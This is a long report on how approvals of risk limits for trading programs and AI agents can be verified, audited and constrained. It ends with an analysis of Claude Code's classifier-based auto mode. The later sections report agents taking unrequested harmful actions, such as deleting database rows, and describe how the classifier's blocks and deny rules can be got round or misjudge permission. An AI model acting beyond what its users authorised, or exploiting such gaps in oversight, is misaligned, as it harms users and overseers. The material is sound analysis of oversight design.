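To prove something about a limit without showing the limit even to an auditor, the firm needs a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the person checking it that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. For the trading limit, the firm could usefully prove that the limit behind the commitment is no higher than the approver's role allows.

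Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, report a working prototype for a related problem. An agent asks a gateway for permission to carry out a plan and attaches a proof of three claims:

- The agent knows the secret behind its public identifier.
- The proof belongs to this plan, which the gateway sees only as a hash.
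- The plan and the agent's private attributes satisfy a policy.

The gateway checks the proof, that the request is recent, and that nobody has used its single-use number before. With such a system, the purchasing agent might convince a supplier that a $90 chair is within its authority without revealing its $100 cap.

The proof is 805 bytes. Over 20 runs on a desktop computer, the prototype took an average of about 62 milliseconds to prepare the data, 352 to create the proof and 309 to check it. These times include starting the software, so a finished product could be faster. Together, the three steps take about 0.7 seconds, longer than the half second between the trading program's orders. The delay would not matter if a proof were needed only when Holt approved a limit.

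The prototype is far from ready for use in an audit. Nobody independent has examined its cryptography. Someone also has to run a one-time setup and destroy the secret values it produces, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Changing the policy's rules requires a new version of the underlying program. The prototype also does not tie a proof to an explicit policy version or to conditions such as the current state of the market.

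Another doubt is that the prototype may calculate the plan's hash outside the proof. The reported total for the policy and the other claims is 531 constraints (the arithmetic conditions that the hidden data must satisfy), but calculating a SHA-256 hash inside a proof of this type normally takes tens of thousands. If the prototype does calculate the hash outside the proof, a dishonest agent might satisfy the policy with one plan and give the gateway the hash of another.

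Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández explain that even a flawless proof would leave two gaps, because the agent might carry out a different plan from the one it proved compliant, and the policy itself might be bad. For example, a valid proof that an order complied with Merrill Lynch's old limit of 5 million shares would not have protected anyone.

Hash chains, Merkle trees and timestamps are much closer to everyday use. Public logs built on Merkle trees already record website certificates. For agents, aiAuthZ has a working hash chain, while Mandato is still being built. Racioppi has not yet measured how long an outsider would take to check a log of a million entries.

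### Who gets to look

The public includes the most potential checkers but usually sees the least of the record. A supervisor can demand almost any record but has many firms to watch and may rarely visit each one. An auditor hired by the firm can spend weeks on its systems, but the firm chooses and pays the auditor and often decides what the audit covers. An auditor could have checked who approved OpenAI's restarts in 2026 without requiring the company to name anyone publicly.

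The approvals for some limits are already public. For example, anyone can compare a trading halt triggered by America's market-wide circuit breakers with the thresholds in the published exchange rules. But these rules apply to a whole market, not to one operator's program.

Lending systems on public blockchains come closer. MakerDAO, an Ethereum-based system later renamed Sky, set a debt ceiling for each type of collateral, the most it would lend against that type. Holders of a voting token approved changes to the ceilings, and anybody could read both the votes and the ceiling in force. The program that made the loans also enforced the ceiling, so an outsider could directly compare the approved ceiling with the one in force. However, the record identified voters by account number, not by name and role. An outsider could see that an account with many tokens had voted for a higher ceiling,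 but not necessarily who owned the account or whether the owner wanted to borrow.

For most other operators, outside checking depends on the rules about records and audits. These rules can differ in how they treat an approval, as four examples show.

SEC Rule 17a-4 governs how American brokers keep records. A broker can keep electronic records in storage that nobody can rewrite or erase. Since amendments in 2022, brokers can instead use a system that keeps a timestamped trail of every change and deletion and can recreate the original. The trail must identify the person who made each change, where applicable. An executive or an outside company with access to the records must also promise to supply them to regulators if the broker does not.

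These requirements help show whether anybody has altered a record, although the rule does not require the broker to lodge hashes with an outsider. The market access rule also requires brokers to keep a written description of their risk controls, documentation of each yearly review and the chief executive's certificates. Neither rule requires a separate record of who approved each limit. If Holt approved the 8,000-share limit by email, the broker would probably have to keep the message for three years as a business communication, but if she approved it in conversation, there might be nothing to keep. The audit trail for the limits database might identify only Priya Nair, who typed in the number.

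Article 9 of RTS 6 deals more directly with approvals, requiring a trading firm's yearly self-assessment to cover its "governance, accountability and approval framework", as well as its algorithms and business continuity plans. Under the text the European Commission adopted, the risk function must tell compliance staff about any deficiencies, and the firm must correct them. The FCA's handbook contains the same duty for British firms.

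ESMA expects firms to go through RTS 6 article by article, state whether they comply with each one and explain their overall conclusion. The form provided by the AFM, which supervises Dutch financial markets, has separate entries for material changes and pre-trade controls. A firm could describe a sensible process in both without listing a single limit or approver. The assessment therefore covers the approval framework, but whether anyone tests individual approvals depends on how thoroughly the firm's auditors work.

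Under Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU directive on which RTS 6 depends, the supervisor may ask a firm for details of the limits on its trading systems. Clients and members of the public have no such right. Because the firm must also timestamp, approve and record material changes, the supervisor has what it needs to trace the 8,000-share limit to Holt.

Illinois SB 315 provides for independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, but it would not bring an auditor to companies that only use the models, such as the invented trading firm or the office with the purchasing agent. Even at a developer, an audit of general safety controls could miss the approvals unless the auditor asked who authorised each limit and whether the running value matches the authorised one.

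**The White House Accord on Super Intelligence** is a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. It creates no new legal requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the accord is a single page long. It has four layers:

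- controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from gaining unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and corrects any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both.

The layers concern whether controls work, and do not specifically require a check of who approved a control's settings. An auditor could confirm that a system refuses an agent's 101st purchase of the day without checking who set the daily limit at 100. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. The companies are to meet regularly and develop standards themselves.

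CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies committed on 3 December to hiring an outside auditor by the end of the month. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committees meet by then. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have minimum standards to audit against.

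People in the auditing business want rules for auditors too. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market protects the public, and also protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them with poor work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Both writers have a commercial interest, since Desai runs a firm that sells these assessments and the other is a professional auditor. But their concern is reasonable, because a company that can choose any auditor and any method can choose undemanding ones.

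| Arrangement | Who checks | Does it reach approvals of limits? |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Regulators, on request | Protects many approval records that exist, but does not require one for each limit |
| RTS 6, Article 9 | Risk staff, internal audit and senior management; the supervisor can examine the result | Covers the approval framework, not necessarily each approval |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditors of large AI developers, from 2028 | Only if the audit includes them |
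| White House accord | An auditor the company hires, and a board committee | Not specifically; it covers general controls |

### Auditing the limits in force

An auditor who wants to test approvals should sample from the limits enforced in the running system. Suppose a trading firm has 1,200 limits across its programs, and 60 have no approval record. A sample from the approvals database, however large, will miss those 60 because the database contains only limits with records. Only a list taken from the enforcement points includes all 1,200.

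The audit could run as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a time without warning and watches staff export every limit in force from every enforcement point. The exchange can supply a list of the firm's connections, which helps to reveal a server that staff have left out.
2. Once the list is final, the auditor draws limits from it at random. If the firm knew the selection in advance, it could tidy up those records first.
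3. For each limit, the auditor finds the approval record and the approver. Did this person's role allow them to approve a limit of this size on that date? If the firm has a timestamped log, the auditor also checks the inclusion proof.
4. The auditor compares the approved value with the running one, including its unit, the programs and stocks it covers, and its expiry.
5. A program compares the whole list with the approvals database. It looks for running limits with no record, and for approved limits that no enforcement point applies. Knight Capital's unenforced capital threshold would have appeared in the second group.
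6. The auditor questions some of the approvers separately. Holt should be able to explain what evidence she saw and why she accepted 2% of daily volume.

Before starting, the auditor should define what counts as an exception, such as a missing record, an approver without the right authority, a value that differs from the approved one, or an expired approval. Otherwise the auditor will be tempted to excuse awkward cases as they turn up.

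A sample of 59 limits is enough for a fairly strong conclusion if it contains no exceptions. Suppose 5% of all the limits had one. The chance that a randomly chosen limit would be clean is then 0.95, and the chance that all 59 would be clean is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485,

or just under 5%. If the true rate were higher, a clean sample would be even less likely. The auditor can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the exception rate is below 5%. With 58 limits the chance would be 5.1%, so 59 is the smallest sample that works.

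If one of the 59 limits has an exception, the auditor can conclude only that the rate is below about 8%. A sample designed to allow for one exception must include 93 limits to show that the rate is below 5%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the auditor needs 299 limits with no exceptions.

An exception rate below 5% can still mean dozens of bad approvals, since 5% of 1,200 limits is 60. If only one limit lacked valid approval, a sample of 59 would have about a one in twenty chance of including it. That limit might be the $5 million daily total, which does more than any other to contain a runaway program. The auditor should therefore examine every limit whose failure could seriously harm the firm, and sample the rest. Comparing values by computer takes almost no effort per limit, so that step should always cover all 1,200.

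The sample also shows the limits only as they stood when staff exported the list, so it would miss a limit that somebody raised without approval in March and lowered again in April. To cover the whole year, the auditor can draw a second sample from the changes that the enforcement points recorded and trace each one to an approver in the same way. If the firm's log has outside timestamps, the firm cannot rewrite the record of those changes shortly before the auditor arrives.

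## When a learned system adjusts the limits

Anna Holt's approval of a limit of 8,000 shares per order expires on 12 January 2027. Suppose the firm then wants a program, called a tuner, to recalibrate the limit every week instead of asking her to approve a new number every three months. (Recalibration is any change to a limit's value, by a person or a program.) The tuner would read recent market data, calculate a new maximum and send it to the enforcement points.

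The main argument for a tuner is that fixed limits go out of date as trading volume changes, and a firm with 1,200 limits cannot have people recheck them all every week. A tuner can also reverse an increase that everyone has forgotten. If Citigroup had tied its price threshold to market conditions in March 2020, the threshold would probably have come back down as prices settled.

### How a program arrives at a number

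Price collars are the easiest limits to automate. A tuning program can tie the width of the collar to volatility, which is how much the price typically moves in a day. If the collar is four times the daily volatility and that volatility is 1.25%, the trading program's orders must be within 5% of the market price, or between $47.50 and $52.50 for a $50 stock. If volatility doubles, the range widens to between $45 and $55, so the collar doesn't block sensible orders just because prices are swinging. But a faulty trading program that sells heavily also makes the price volatile. If the tuning program uses only the last half hour of prices, the fault will widen the collar that should limit the trading program's orders.

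A tuner can also fit a warning threshold to past alerts. Suppose the soft block warns at 7,000 shares, and Tom Reyes, the trader, has confirmed 49 of the last 50 orders that triggered it. The tuner counts 49 false alarms and raises the threshold. This is justified only if Reyes checked each order, and the data don't show whether he did or clicked without reading.

For order sizes, a firm can use a market-impact model, which estimates how far an order will move the price. A common rule of thumb is that the move grows with the square root of the order's share of daily volume:

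*I* = *c* × √(*Q* / *V*)

Here *I* is the price move, *Q* the size of the order, *V* the daily volume, and *c* a number that the firm estimates from past trades. If the firm will accept a move of at most 0.5%, the largest permissible order is

*Q* = *V* × (0.5% / *c*)²

With a volume of 400,000 shares and *c* at 3.16%, the calculated limit is 10,000 shares, which matches the invented study of past trades. But if new data lower the estimate of *c* by 30%, to 2.21%, the limit roughly doubles to 20,400 shares. Someone who saw only the change in *c* could easily miss this. There would also be little evidence for the new limit, because the firm's earlier limits kept it from sending many orders that large.

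### What the approver approves

| Object of the approval | Example for the order-size limit | What can change without a fresh decision |
|---|---|---|
| A value | 8,000 shares | Nothing |
| A formula | 2% of average daily volume over 20 trading days | The limit, as volume changes |
| A model | The market-impact model, with *c* estimated again every week | The limit, as volume and *c* change |
| An approved range | 4,000 to 10,000 shares | The limit, between those two figures |

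Holt can work out the consequences of a formula in advance. An average volume of 300,000 shares gives a limit of 6,000, and 600,000 gives 12,000. She can examine a model's past results, but she cannot calculate next month's limit because it depends on trades that have not happened yet.

An approved range is the interval within which a program may move a limit without new approval. Holt doesn't know what the limit will be on a given day, but she knows the worst case is the top of the range. She should judge that value as if it were a fixed limit, because the tuner might keep the limit there every day.

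Under this test, a range that goes up to 12,000 shares is hard to justify in normal markets. In the firm's study of past trades, orders that large moved the price sharply. They would also exceed Holt's authority, so the decision would go to Ruth Pell, the chief risk officer.

A firm can combine these approvals by letting a model choose the value within a range. It should also keep that model separate from the trading program, because a model that chose both the orders and their maximum size could raise the maximum to permit any order.

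A learned limit would also be harder to explain than the one-line checks that Racioppi wants in Mandato. The enforcement point would still simply compare the order with the maximum, but anyone explaining the maximum would have to explain the model that set it.

### Fifty-two small increases

Suppose the firm's policy requires a full review only when a limit changes by 10% or more, and the tuner raises the 8,000-share limit by 2% a week. After *n* weeks the limit is 8,000 × 1.02ⁿ shares.

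| Weekly increases | Limit in shares | Total increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,160 | 2% |
| 4 | 8,659 | 8% |
| 5 | 8,833 | 10% |
| 20 | 11,888 | 49% |
| 21 | 12,125 | 52% |
| 52 | 22,403 | 180% |

The fifth change takes the total increase past 10%, but no single change triggers a review. After a year, a single order could be worth $1.12 million, or 5.6% of the stock's normal daily volume. An approved ceiling of 12,000 shares would stop the 21st increase, and a ceiling of 10,000 would stop the 12th.

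At $50 a share, the $400,000 maximum order value would still block any order above 8,000 shares, so the drift does harm only if the tuner raises that limit too. Even then, the $5 million daily limit would cap the day's selling, but a runaway program could send $4.5 million of orders in a second and a half.

Steady increases are appropriate if trading in the stock is growing at the same rate, but a limit can also rise because of the behaviour it is supposed to restrain. Suppose the tuner sets each week's limit at 1.29 times the largest order of the week before. While the largest order is 6,200 shares, the limit stays at about 8,000. Then a fault makes the trading program send an order for the full 8,000, and the next limit is 10,320. If the program keeps sending the largest orders allowed, the tuner will have raised the limit to about 22,150 after four weeks while following its approved formula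 exactly.

A tuner that learns from past records can undervalue a limit that prevents rare mistakes. Suppose the limit blocks ten good orders a week, at a cost of $50 each, and prevents one $1 million mistake every five years. Preventing that mistake saves an average of about $3,850 a week, far more than the $500 the limit costs. But a tuner that learns from one year's records has roughly a four in five chance of seeing no serious mistake, in which case loosening the limit appears to save money and cost nothing. People therefore have to give the tuner the cost of a serious mistake and examples of the orders they want the limit to stop.

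### Three pieces of European guidance

Three parts of the 2026 briefing from ESMA are hard to reconcile when a program tunes the limits:

- **Dynamic updating.** Where feasible, it is good practice to measure the market impact of the firm's orders during the trading day and update its pre-trade controls accordingly.
- **Human involvement.** Any change to the parameters of a hard block should involve risk management and compliance.
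- **Accumulation.** Firms should manage the risk that small recalibrations add up to a material change in a model's output that nobody has tested.

If the tuner updates the limit every ten minutes, it makes 39 changes in a 6.5-hour trading day, too many for risk and compliance staff to discuss each one.

An approved range clearly permits dynamic updating, but whether it provides enough human involvement depends on what counts as a parameter. The more natural reading is that risk and compliance staff must help set the range and the method, and must take part again if either changes. If every new value counted as a parameter, staff would have to take part in all 39 changes. This would make dynamic updating practically impossible, which ESMA can hardly have intended. But the briefing does not mention approved ranges, so a supervisor could take a stricter view.

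The firm can reduce this uncertainty by making the top of the range a fixed hard block that only people can change, and letting the tuner move a second, tighter limit beneath it. The fixed block has to be low enough to protect the market by itself, because otherwise the firm is still relying on the tuned limit.

A range is less effective against the accumulation of small increases. It caps the total change, but a limit could still rise from 8,000 shares to 11,888 within a range that ends at 12,000 without anyone testing the higher values. ESMA's warning about recalibrations appears in its guidance on testing algorithms rather than on setting controls, but the same reasoning applies to both. The briefing defines a material change as one that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Its examples include changed risk thresholds and retrained machine-learning components.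 Although a single 2% increase barely affects the risk, 52 such increases clearly change it.

ESMA also considers it good practice to test controls after every recalibration, before putting them into use. A weekly tuner could do this automatically by sending a test order one share above each new limit, with the exchange connection switched off. If the limits update every ten minutes, the firm could test both ends of the range and several values in between before approving the range. These tests show that the block works at each value, but the firm still has to compare the value with trading volume and the size of legitimate orders to judge whether it is sensible.

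So a range does not satisfy all three parts by itself. It comes close if risk and compliance staff help set it, the firm tests the whole range, and somebody reviews the total change since the last full approval.

### What trading firms do now

*AI in Trading* (2026), a report by the industry standards body FMSB based on discussions with its members, finds that firms mostly use AI in small parts of larger trading systems, for example to forecast prices or assess liquidity. Price collars, order-size limits and position limits sit outside the AI and check its output before anything reaches the market. FMSB says that AI within the control layer itself is "not currently observed" in wholesale markets, but that it is conceivable and could create new systemic risks.

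Some firms may still let a program tune their limits. The report leaves out simple regressions and decision trees, which firms have used for years, and a collar that follows volatility needs nothing more advanced. In one of the report's illustrative cases, a currency dealer's market-impact models update themselves on live data. They feed the dealer's pricing and trading algorithms, and independent controls check the resulting trades. If the dealer followed the European advice on dynamic updating and let those models adjust its size limits, the models would become part of the controls without any new technology.

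In another illustrative case, a bond-trading agent treats a price movement as a signal, without recognising that its own trades caused it, and trades faster. Two firms' agents might also react to the same event and withdraw from the market together. Tuners that learn from live prices could behave in much the same way. If several firms' tuners cut their limits at once, the market could lose many of its buyers, even if each cut is prudent for the individual firm.

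FMSB argues that there will be practical limits to explaining how complex models reach their decisions, and that firms should concentrate on monitoring outputs and keeping independent controls. ESMA asks for more explanation, concluding from existing rules that trading algorithms should be explainable and that a firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions.

Monitoring outputs works better for forecasts than for limits. Anyone can check a 10:00 forecast of the 11:00 price at 11:00. A limit that is too high produces no visible error until a bad order arrives, which is partly why Merrill Lynch's limits passed its reviews.

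A firm can get an earlier warning by keeping a fixed set of bad orders, some from real mistakes and some invented, and checking every new limit against them. Suppose the set contains orders for 9,000, 12,000, 20,000 and 80,000 shares. The original limit of 8,000 blocks all four. The sixth weekly increase takes the limit to 9,009, and the order for 9,000 gets through. If nobody acts, by the end of the year only the order for 80,000 is still blocked.

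Neither ESMA nor FMSB gives figures on whether tuned limits perform better than fixed ones. A firm could test this by running the tuner for three months without enforcing its values, then counting the good orders each kind of limit would have blocked and the bad orders each would have let through.

### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, regulators can approve changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers devices that use AI. A manufacturer applying to sell such a device submits a plan with three parts: the intended changes, how it will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The current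 edition of the guidance (2025) recommends the same three parts.

The reason is similar to the case for tuned limits. The article *Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues that traditional approval assumes a device will stay the same, so it is poorly suited to software that evolves with new data.

Several of the FDA's recommendations would also help to control a tuner:

- The plan should contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For automatic updates, it may help to set clear boundaries on their range.
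- Tests should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version.
- If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it records the failure and does not make the change.
- The manufacturer should assess the cumulative effect of all the planned changes.

A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application, and so will most changes to the plan itself. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks legal action, including seizure of the device.

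One of the agency's hypothetical examples resembles a tuner that learns from past alerts. In the example, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms, but the new version's sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) must stay within a set margin of the original device's.

The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original sensitivity is 95%, the margin is two percentage points, and each retraining loses one point. After the third retraining, sensitivity is 92%, three points below the original, so that version fails. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, every version would pass, and after ten retrainings the software would detect only 85% of emergencies. Comparison with the latest version is still useful because it catches sudden losses.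 If one update raised sensitivity to 98% and the next cut it to 94%, the device would still be within two points of the original but four points worse than the version hospitals were using.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 such devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had these plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update made under one such plan to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the original targets for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears). It also had to perform no worse than the previous version in patient subgroups.

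The comparison with trading limits has weaknesses. An outside regulator authorises the device plan, while a trading firm would approve its own range. A manufacturer can test its software on patients whose diagnosis is known, but a firm has few known mistakes to test a limit on. Fibresolve also stays fixed between updates, and its manufacturer evaluates each new version before release. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates but recognises that they add complexity, so its procedure is a better model for a limit that changes every quarter than for one that changes every ten minutes.

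### Comparing the remedies

The table applies six remedies to the 2% weekly increases, assuming that the tuner is retrained before each increase and the market has not changed.

| Remedy | Highest limit without a fresh human decision | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed outer limit of 12,000 shares | 11,888 | The outer limit can go out of date |
| Cumulative change budget of 10% | 8,659 | About ten reviews a year if the growth is genuine |
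| Free tightening, with approval needed to loosen | 8,000 | The limit can get stuck too low |
| Approval that expires on retraining | 8,000, then the fallback limit | Staff may avoid useful retraining |
| Frozen reference model with a 10% tolerance | 8,659 | The reference goes out of date |
| Formal human act before each change | 8,000 | Somebody has to read every proposal |

A fixed outer limit is the simplest remedy and the hardest to defeat, because it applies no matter what goes wrong inside the tuner. But it allows drift of nearly 50% in this example, and it needs its own review date.

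A cumulative change budget limits the total increase since the last full review. It catches the drift much sooner, as long as only a review can renew the budget. A 10% budget that renewed itself every quarter could still let a limit of 8,000 shares reach about 11,700 in a year. The firm should count the net increase from the last reviewed value. Otherwise, a limit that only moved up and down around 8,000 would use up the budget.

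The tuner can be allowed to lower the limit without approval because a lower limit is usually safer. However, if it cuts the limit from 8,000 shares by 2% a week during a quiet period, the thirteenth cut brings the limit to 6,152, which starts to block legitimate orders for 6,200. If every increase then needs approval, Holt will receive a stream of routine requests and may stop reading them carefully. It is better to let the tuner raise the limit back to 8,000 by itself and require approval only above that. The limit also needs a floor, so that the tuner cannot stop the program while the program is reducing a dangerous position.

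If Holt's approval expires whenever staff retrain the tuner, a new model can't operate under an approval she gave to an old one. But if they retrain it weekly, she has to approve it 52 times a year, and staff may stop retraining to avoid the paperwork. The firm could keep the approval in force after a routine new estimate of *c* and end it when somebody changes the type of model, its data sources or its objective. Since a new estimate of *c* can double the limit, this exception is safe only if the limit has to stay within a range.

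A frozen reference model helps to separate changes in the market from changes in the tuner. The firm keeps the approved version and runs it on the same data as the current one. Suppose the tuner proposes 9,700 shares. If volume has risen to 480,000 and the reference gives 9,600, the increase probably reflects the market. If volume is still 400,000 and the reference gives 8,000, the proposal is 21% above the reference with no market change to explain it, and the firm should hold it for review. The comparison does not detect faulty data, because both versions would use the same wrong volume.

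The strictest remedy is to let the program propose changes but not make them. Racioppi cites Dedalo, a system that helps small Italian municipalities sort incoming documents. Dedalo can derive new rules from patterns in the data, but the rules take effect only after a formal administrative act. Racioppi suggests that a records manager could give these approvals by signing updates to a mandate. Under this remedy, the tuner would propose a trading limit of 8,160 shares, but the limit would stay at 8,000 until Holt signed a new version.

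Having a named person formally approve every value produces the clearest approval record, but it also takes the most time. If a firm's tuners proposed weekly changes to all 1,200 of its limits and each took two minutes to read, reviewing them would take 40 hours a week, and two minutes is hardly enough to check the evidence. Formal approval therefore suits a few limits whose failure could threaten the firm, such as the $5 million daily total.

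For the order-size limit, a combination is probably best. Holt could approve a range of 4,000 to 10,000 shares for three months, with a fixed hard block at 10,000. The tuner could move the limit freely up to 8,800, 10% above the last reviewed value of 8,000, and would need her approval to go higher. This is looser than requiring approval for every increase above 8,000, but it spares her the smallest requests. If she approved a higher value after a full review, the 10% would be measured from that value, with the hard block still at 10,000.

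Her approval record would then need the range, the method, the tuner's version and the test results from both ends of the range. For each recalibration, the log should keep the new value and the data behind it. With those entries, an auditor could rerun the same version and check that it gives the same limit. FMSB regards reproducible outputs as the minimum for validating a model.

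## When a learned system approves individual actions

Anna Holt can confine a tuner to an approved range of numbers. Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer, are harder to confine because they may propose thousands of different actions. Developers used to approve these actions one by one, but now a second language model often approves them instead.

The best-documented case is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the old default, under which Claude Code asked the user to approve every command and file change. Users could turn the prompts off to leave a long task running unattended, but then hardly anything checked the agent's commands. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a separate model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

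Auto mode became the default for individual and team plans on 14 August. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Runs with no user present still start in manual mode, as do sessions in organisations using Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law.

### Fixed rules first, then the classifier

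Suppose that on 2 December 2026, Priya Nair asks Claude Code to repair the fault that made the selling program repeat a finished sale. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the product's documentation, sets out the order of the checks, with some exceptions:

1. Fixed rules apply first. A deny rule blocks an action, an ask rule sends it to Nair, and an allow rule lets it through. An allow rule covers the command that tests the selling program, so the tests run.
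2. The agent may read files and edit those in the project folder without approval, so it can change the selling program's code.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier. It lets the agent upload the repaired code to the firm's repository, but blocks an attempt to delete a colleague's old work there, which Nair never mentioned.
4. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route or asks Nair.

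If the firm keeps the 8,000-share limit in a file in the same folder, the second step would let the agent change it to 80,000 without a check by the classifier. The firm would then depend on its rule that Holt must approve changes to that line before they go live.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The classifier therefore does not see the agent's arguments for a bad command or any instructions hidden in a web page. But if the agent tries to cancel job 123, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found that number in a search or made it up.

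The classifier has two kinds of block. Nair can clear a soft block by naming the exact action. "Force-push this branch", which means overwriting the history of one line of work, is specific enough, but "clean up the repo" is not. The other kind covers actions that the classifier should always deny, whatever Nair writes, such as sending the firm's code or passwords to an outside site.

Nair can get around even the always-denied list by leaving auto mode or running the command herself. The list is also written in ordinary sentences, which a language model has to interpret. An administrator can set a firmer limit by putting a deny rule in the organisation's managed settings. The software checks this rule before the classifier runs, and developers cannot override it. But a deny rule for a command matches particular wording, so a differently written command with the same effect may get through.

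Administrators can fix the starting mode for everyone or disable auto mode. Developers can add to the classifier's rules but cannot remove the administrator's entries. However, Anthropic warns that a developer's exception can override an organisation's soft block, so anything the organisation needs to prevent belongs in a stronger rule.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Approving the next prompt switches auto mode on again, so a tired user can undo this safeguard with one click. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a similar reviewer with a firmer stop. According to *Auto-review*, also from OpenAI, three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn.

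### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did no harm, because only the text was different.)

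Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the classifier and the testers to approve every command would have stopped 943, six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of what the classifier missed, so they would have added very little as a second check.

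Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless. The same tendency may have affected the Citigroup trader who dismissed 711 alerts. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. Choosing at random when the dangerous prompt appeared would help separate the two explanations, but Anthropic does not say whether it did so.

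Anthropic ran the study on its own product and had an interest in the result. The testers were not protecting their own code, and a developer whose database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. Even if developers at work refused commands at four times the testers' rate, they would refuse only 54% of them, compared with the classifier's 89%.

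The comparison also leaves out harmless commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Excessive blocking is unlikely to explain the result, because an earlier version of the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

A more serious doubt is that planted commands may not resemble an agent's real mistakes. A classifier should fairly easily recognise a clearly dangerous command in the middle of an unrelated task, but real mistakes often look like a reasonable way of doing what the user asked. The earlier version missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

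In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. The classifier therefore misjudged whether someone with the right to authorise the action had done so, which is what an approver has to establish.

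### Approvals and harm in ordinary use

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. The company takes this as a sign that people read plans more carefully than prompts.

The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves even more, about 99% of the requests it receives. Users may also reject a plan without seeing any danger in it. In Claude Code, the user rejects a plan by choosing to keep planning and telling Claude what to change, so many of the rejections behind the 39% figure were probably requests for a better plan.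 These rejections do suggest that users had read the plan.

Anthropic also compared harm in real manual and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions.

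Users chose the mode themselves, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about selected customers, an engineer at the software company Gusto says he leaves auto mode whenever he works on live infrastructure. Anthropic recommends manual review for such work. Manual sessions may therefore contain more opportunities for serious harm, however well people review the commands.

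The percentages also depend on what the monitoring flags. If it flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 265 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, the reported rates would give about six seriously harmful sessions in each group, and the two modes would be equally safe. Anthropic does not publish the number of sessions it flagged in each mode. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar tasks to the two modes and count harm in all sessions.

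### Outside tests and criticism

Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the comparison between testers and the classifier. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the closest experiment, by Yan. In Yan's experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work by approving each action, leaving approval to a model, or writing a policy in advance. The written policies blocked less overreach than either alternative, and most of the overreaching actions went ahead with a person's explicit approval. The experiment supports Anthropic's doubts about human approval, but it also suggests that people may write poor rules.

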